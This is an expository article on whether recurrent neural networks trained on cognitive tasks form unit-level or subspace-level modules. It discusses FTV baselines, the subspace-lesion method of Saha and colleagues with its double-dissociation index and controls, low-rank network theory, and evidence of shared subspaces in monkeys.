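The 2019 paper used a random rotation as a baseline. The distribution of FTVs after this rotation depends on how many directions the activity occupies, and the FTVs are not all zero.

Suppose a large network varies equally along *k* random directions in task A and along *k* other random directions in task B. A unit's two task variances are then independent sums of *k* squared random numbers, and the FTVs have the density

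$$p(x) \propto (1 - x^2)^{k/2 - 1}, \qquad -1 < x < 1$$

| Directions per task | Units with FTV beyond ±0.5 | Mean absolute FTV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.38 |
| 8 | 14% | 0.27 |

With one direction per task, two-thirds of the units look specialized even though the directions are unrelated to the units. As the number of directions per task increases, the differences average out and the FTVs cluster around zero.

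For Anti and DM 1, the figures for the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues (30% and 0.39) are almost exactly what four randomly oriented directions per task would give. Four is plausible, since encoding an angle on a circle takes at least two directions. The figures for the softplus networks (74% and 0.74) are higher than even one direction per task would give, so their units line up with the tasks better than random orientation allows in this simple model.

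These summary figures also fit other explanations, including a single cloud of units with a modest spread. But two tasks with entirely separate directions should produce a broad peak around zero if those directions are not aligned with single units, so the peak is not evidence that the tasks share a computation.

### Task relations in tanh networks

Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks do have clusters that are "simply not aligned to unit axes". Their main evidence is that the correlations of unit variances between task periods followed a similar pattern in tanh and softplus networks.

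A measure built from single units can detect structure that isn't aligned with them, because each direction leaves a characteristic pattern of variances across the units. Suppose activity in two periods varies along the direction (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in a network of four units. The units' variances are proportional to 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 in both periods, so the correlation between the periods is 1. In a third period, activity varies along (0.4, −0.8, 0.2, −0.4), which is orthogonal to the first direction. The variances are then proportional to 0.16, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16, and their correlation with those of the other two periods is −0.15. The correlation distinguishes the two directions even though all four units contribute to both.

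A more direct measure is how much of the variance in one period's activity falls along the main directions of another's. Rotating the activity rotates both sets of directions together, so the measure doesn't change. In five softplus networks, the team found that activity in the two category tasks varied along much the same directions while the network processed a stimulus, whereas activity in Anti and RT Go overlapped little.

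However, similar relations between tasks don't imply distinct groups of directions, and a direction can carry a lot of variance without the network depending on it. The correlations therefore don't justify calling the off-axis structure "clusters". Testing for modules requires removing the directions.

### Permutations, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues developed a method for finding such directions and removing them. It multiplies the list of hidden activities **h** by a matrix *Q* and divides the result into three blocks:

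$$Q\mathbf{h} = [\,\mathbf{z}_A,\ \mathbf{z}_B,\ \mathbf{z}_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first block is meant for task A, the second for task B, and the residual for everything else. The residual matters because a network trained on 11 tasks has to represent much more than the two under study.

The method allows three kinds of matrix:

- A **permutation** only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units. Success at this level is unit-level modularity.
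- An **orthogonal** matrix rotates the activity and preserves all lengths and angles. The blocks are then perpendicular subspaces.
- An **invertible** matrix can also stretch and shear the activity, so the blocks can correspond to directions that are not perpendicular. A limit on the condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, prevents extreme distortions.

Every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so each kind of modularity implies the next.

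Two directions in a plane show how much weaker the last requirement is. Suppose activity lies along one line in task A and along another in task B, with an angle φ between them. A permutation separates the tasks only if the lines coincide with the units' axes. A rotation separates them only if φ is 90 degrees. An invertible matrix can separate them at any angle above zero, with a condition number of

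$$\kappa = \cot(\varphi/2)$$

The condition number is 1 at 90 degrees, 1.7 at 60 degrees and 11.4 at 10 degrees. So almost any two low-dimensional patterns are linearly separable in the strict mathematical sense, and the claim is meaningful mainly because of the limit on the condition number.

The lesion also disrupts the network more when the angle φ between directions A and B is small. Removing A while preserving B can enlarge other activity by a factor of up to 1/sin φ, which is 5.8 at 10 degrees. Repeating this at every time step can push the network into states that did not occur in training.

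### Training the map

The matrix has to come from a search, because nobody knows the right directions in advance. For each pair of tasks, Saha and colleagues trained *Q* together with two linear readouts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f_A(\mathbf{z}_A),\, y^A\big) + L_{\text{task}}\big(f_B(\mathbf{z}_B),\, y^B\big) + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$$

Here *y*<sup>A</sup> and *y*<sup>B</sup> are the correct outputs, *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> are the readouts, and the last term keeps *Q* within its permitted kind. The loss rewards each block for being sufficient for its own task, but no term directly penalizes block A for holding information about task B.

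Two other steps do favor separation. First, the search starts from the units' FTVs, with the units most specific to A in one block and the units most specific to B in the other, and the linear search then continues from the best rotation. Second, the team estimated how well the current blocks dissociated the tasks every 100 rounds of training, and at the end they kept the version with the highest estimate.

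The final test was a lesion on new trials. At every time step, the team multiplied the hidden activity by *Q*, set one block to zero, converted the result back with the inverse of *Q* and let the network continue. They ran 500 trials per task with no lesion, with block A set to zero and with block B set to zero.

### The double-dissociation index

To summarize the six accuracies, the team defined a double-dissociation index (DDI):

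$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\Big(\min\big(\Delta_1^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_2^{\text{sel}}\big) - \max\big(\Delta_1^{\text{col}}, \Delta_2^{\text{col}}\big),\ 0\Big)$$

The selective drops Δ<sup>sel</sup> are the performance losses on the task each lesion targets, and the collateral drops Δ<sup>col</sup> are the losses on the other task. The index compares the smaller selective drop with the larger collateral drop, so a good result from one lesion can't make up for a poor result from the other.

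The team also trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the color of a stimulus, much as in Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2. Their average accuracies with linear maps provide a worked example:

| | Motion | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Without the motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Without the color block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Without the residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The selective drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Although the scale ends at 1, the highest score one could reasonably expect is about 0.37, because with two possible answers a lesion that removes all relevant information still leaves 50% accuracy. The dissociation is therefore fairly strong.

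Scores from tasks with different chance levels are therefore hard to compare. The index also sets every negative value to zero, so a score of 0.00 could mean that both lesions did equal damage everywhere or that each did more damage to the wrong task.

### Anti and DM 1

For the cognitive tasks, the networks had 256 units and reached more than 95% accuracy on all 11 tasks. The scores for Anti against DM 1 were:

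| Blocks | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | Between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, even the simple ranking by FTV separates the tasks, which agrees with the 2019 lesion results. In the tanh networks, the search found no grouping of units that does much better than zero, but a rotation produces a clear double dissociation. This is good evidence that the two tasks depend on different directions of activity in a network whose units don't specialize. Unlike the correlations between task periods, this evidence is causal.

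The linear scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best across all the block sizes and condition-number limits that the team tried. In the softplus networks, the score falls slightly, from 0.73 with the rotation to 0.70 with the linear map. The linear search starts from the rotation and should not do worse by its own estimate, so that estimate must differ from the final lesion test.

The softplus score of 0.73 means that the lesion lowers accuracy on DM 1 by at least 73 percentage points, to at most 27%. A network that had lost only the ability to compare the two stimuli could still respond toward one of them at random and be right about half the time. The lesion must therefore disrupt more than the comparison, perhaps the response itself. Finding separate subspaces for two tasks does not show that each subspace performs a single operation, and that claim needs the same additional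 evidence here as it does for clusters of units.

### Could the search create the separation?

A flexible search that aims to separate two tasks might succeed on any network. Saha and colleagues include several controls for this problem in their appendix.

#### Closely related tasks

They tested two other pairs of cognitive tasks. DM 1 and Dly DM 1 make the same comparison with and without a delay, and DM 1 and Ctx DM 1 make it with and without an irrelevant modality. Even with the most favorable linear settings, neither pair dissociated:

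| Pair | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM 1 | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| DM 1 and Dly DM 1 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| DM 1 and Ctx DM 1 | 0.048 | 0.002 |

Each task has its own rule input, so the search might have separated any pair of tasks just by finding their two rule signals. It evidently did not do so for the pairs where it failed. But related tasks tend to have similar rule weights, so rule signals could still contribute to the result for Anti and DM 1. Replacing each block with its within-task average instead of zero would test this.

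The related pairs were also an easy control. If Dly DM 1 uses everything that DM 1 uses, no lesion can impair DM 1 and spare Dly DM 1, however flexible the map is. The three pairs are also a small sample of the 55 possible with 11 tasks. Testing pairs that share some steps but not others, such as Go and Anti, would show whether the index falls gradually as tasks have more in common.

#### Random maps and shuffled answers

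The appendix has two stricter controls for the ten motion-and-color networks. The team compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretch the activity by the same amounts in random directions. They also repeated the search five times per network after shuffling the correct answers.

| Map | Average DDI |
|---|---|
| Learned with the true answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same stretching | 0.0009 |
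| Learned with shuffled answers | 0.010 |

No control map matched the learned map for the same network. The dissociation therefore depends on a real relation between the activity and the task. Distorting the activity or optimizing toward arbitrary targets is not enough to produce it.

In these networks, permutations and rotations scored close to zero for every block size from 2 to 50 dimensions, while the score for linear maps rose until each block had about 15 to 20 dimensions. The directions for motion and color are therefore separable but not perpendicular. Removing the residual lowered both accuracies by about 15 points, so the network also relies on activity that belongs to neither block.

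Blocks with many dimensions were necessary because removing a single direction could have little effect on performance, even if that direction predicted a task variable well. The team used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the color evidence. Each accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in its variable, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

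#### Untrained networks

None of these controls uses an untrained network, so they don't show that training created the separate subspaces. Random directions are nearly perpendicular in a large network. With 256 units, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.06. The network's activity on two tasks with different inputs might therefore lie along separable directions before any training.

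One control for this test is to freeze random recurrent weights and train only the output weights until the network performs both tasks as well as possible. This is better than testing an untrained network, which can't perform the tasks and so has no accuracy to lose. If the search finds an equally strong dissociation in the control network, the separation comes from high-dimensional mixing and not from learned modules. Subspace modularity would still be a correct description of such a network, but we would learn much less from it about how the network organizes its computations.

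#### Image and language models

The team also applied the three kinds of map to image models, looking for separate subspaces for an image's content and its artistic style. They measured whether an image's nearest neighbors in each block shared the intended property. In one model, Swin Base, after a permutation, neighbors in the style block were 1.1 times as likely as neighbors in the content block to share the image's style. The ratio was 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a linear map. With shuffled labels, the ratios stayed close to 1.

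In another control, the team tried to separate the content of an image from its category. The search failed, as it should, because the content determines the category. In language models, linear maps also separated syntax from meaning much better than permutations did. These experiments support the method, but they measure only what the blocks contain. The team did not remove the blocks and test behavior, so the causal evidence comes only from the recurrent networks.

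### When shared units are enough

If subspaces can keep tasks apart, it is unclear why a network should ever need separate groups of units. Low-rank networks give a useful answer. In these networks, the recurrent weights are a sum of a few simple components. With a single component, the weight from unit *j* to unit *i* is

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\, m_i\, n_j$$

where *N* is the number of units. Each unit has one number *n* that sets how strongly it contributes to a shared signal, and one number *m* that sets how strongly it receives that signal. The recurrent input to the whole layer is always the same pattern, scaled up or down. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* (2024) uses such networks because their activity stays in a few dimensions and is easier to interpret, as the paper explains.

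A network's units form a single population, or type, if every unit's numbers come from the same Gaussian distribution, and several populations if they come from different ones. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, found that one population is enough for various tasks, but that flexible input-output mappings require several.

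The reason lies in the slope of the activation function. A unit near its limit, or a silent ReLU unit, hardly responds to a small change in its input. A context signal can therefore weaken a unit's response to a stimulus by moving the unit to a flatter part of the function. For stimulus *s*, the layer's total effect on a shared signal is roughly

$$E_s = \big\langle g_i\, w_{i,s}\, n_i \big\rangle_i$$

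where *g<sub>i</sub>* is the unit's slope and *w<sub>i,s</sub>* its input weight from the stimulus. In a single bell-shaped cloud, the average slope factors out of this expression. If the effects of motion and color are both 0.6 at full slope, halving the average slope reduces both to 0.3. The context can't suppress one without the other.

With two populations, context can weaken one input without affecting the other. If one population carries motion and the other color, a context that reduces only the second population's slope to a tenth of its value leaves motion at 0.6 and lowers color from 0.6 to 0.06. Groups 1 and 2 in the 2019 network work in essentially this way.

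*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* reaches a similar conclusion for a network that had to select the relevant stimulus in each of two contexts. The experimenters kept the stimulus input weights and the output weights fixed at random values, and trained only the context inputs and the recurrent weights. The trained network had a non-random population structure, in which the context gated groups of units.

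This is compatible with the results from the tanh networks that judged motion or color, in which no division of the units produced a dissociation. The formula requires only that a unit's change in slope be related to the stimulus it carries, which can be satisfied by two distinct populations or by a smooth relation across all the units. Networks can also use more dimensions than the simplest low-rank models. The theory therefore explains why context-dependent tasks favor differences between units, but not why those differences should form clusters.

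#### Switching among many tasks

The same slope limits how many tasks can share all their units. If the recurrent weights contain one low-rank component per task, with unrelated random directions, then each unit takes part in every task and the tasks' subspaces are almost perpendicular. In a linear network, these tasks would hardly interfere.

In a nonlinear network, the tasks' components interfere through their shared average slope *g*. In the simplest case, the activity for task *k* grows if *gD<sub>k</sub>* is above 1 and decays if it is below 1, where *D<sub>k</sub>* is the strength of the task's component. Suppose the strengths are 2.0 for task 1 and 1.8 for task 2. As activity grows, the units approach their limits and the slope falls. It settles at 0.5, where *gD<sub>1</sub>* is 1 and the activity for task 1 holds steady. At that slope *gD<sub>2</sub>* is 0.9, so the activity for task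 2 dies out.

The strongest task always dominates, however well separated the subspaces are. In a single population, an input along task 2's directions doesn't make task 2 dominate, because it changes the slope for both tasks equally. When the strength of task 2 is raised from 1.8 to 2.2, the slope settles at about 0.45 and task 1 decays instead. With very many tasks, the small overlaps between subspaces add up to chaotic fluctuations, but a moderate increase in one component can still select its task.

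The network in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* has such a mechanism. One part produces signals that scale the low-rank components of the other, much as chemicals in the brain can change the strength of connections. Shared units can therefore be enough if something adjusts the effective connections. If a network has only ordinary inputs, such as the rule inputs of the cognitive tasks, differences between units become more useful.

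### Shared subspaces in monkeys

The best evidence for reusable subspaces in the brain comes from Tafazoli and colleagues, who recorded neurons while monkeys switched between three tasks. As Neuroscience News' *Brain Rebuilds New Skills Using "Cognitive LEGO Blocks"* describes, two macaques saw colored blobs and judged either the shape (a bunny or the letter T) or the color (red or green). They answered by looking in one of four directions. The tasks overlapped in a useful way:

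| Task | Judgment | Eye movements |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Bunny or T | First pair of directions |
| Color, version 1 | Red or green | First pair of directions |
| Color, version 2 | Red or green | Second pair of directions |

If the brain builds tasks from reusable parts, the two color tasks should share a representation of color, while the shape task and one color task should share a representation of the response. Tafazoli and colleagues found both shared representations. In each task, activity in the relevant sensory subspace was transformed into activity in the relevant motor subspace. The animals had to discover which task was current, and they engaged the subspaces according to their changing belief about it. Representations irrelevant to the current task became weaker.

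*Cognitive Control*, a review, reports that the subspaces generalized most strongly in the lateral prefrontal cortex. It also describes related evidence from people following new combinations of familiar rules. Decoders trained on brain scans from familiar tasks could identify the same components in tasks the participants had never done.

Tasks can also share some directions but not others. In the economic networks of Battista and colleagues, choosing among three goods used most of the directions that choosing between two did, plus one more for the third option. Comparing subspaces captures this partial overlap, which a count of clusters has no natural way to express.

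The monkeys' neurons may still form specialized groups. A subspace for color could consist of a few dedicated neurons or of a pattern across all of them, and a measure that ignores rotation gives the same result in both cases. In Princeton University's announcement of the study, carried by Neuroscience News, senior author Tim Buschman said that "one set of neurons might discriminate color", which sounds like unit-level modularity. One could test this by comparing the recorded neurons' selectivity for color before and after randomly rotating their activity. If rotation doesn't reduce selectivity, the color module exists only at the population level.
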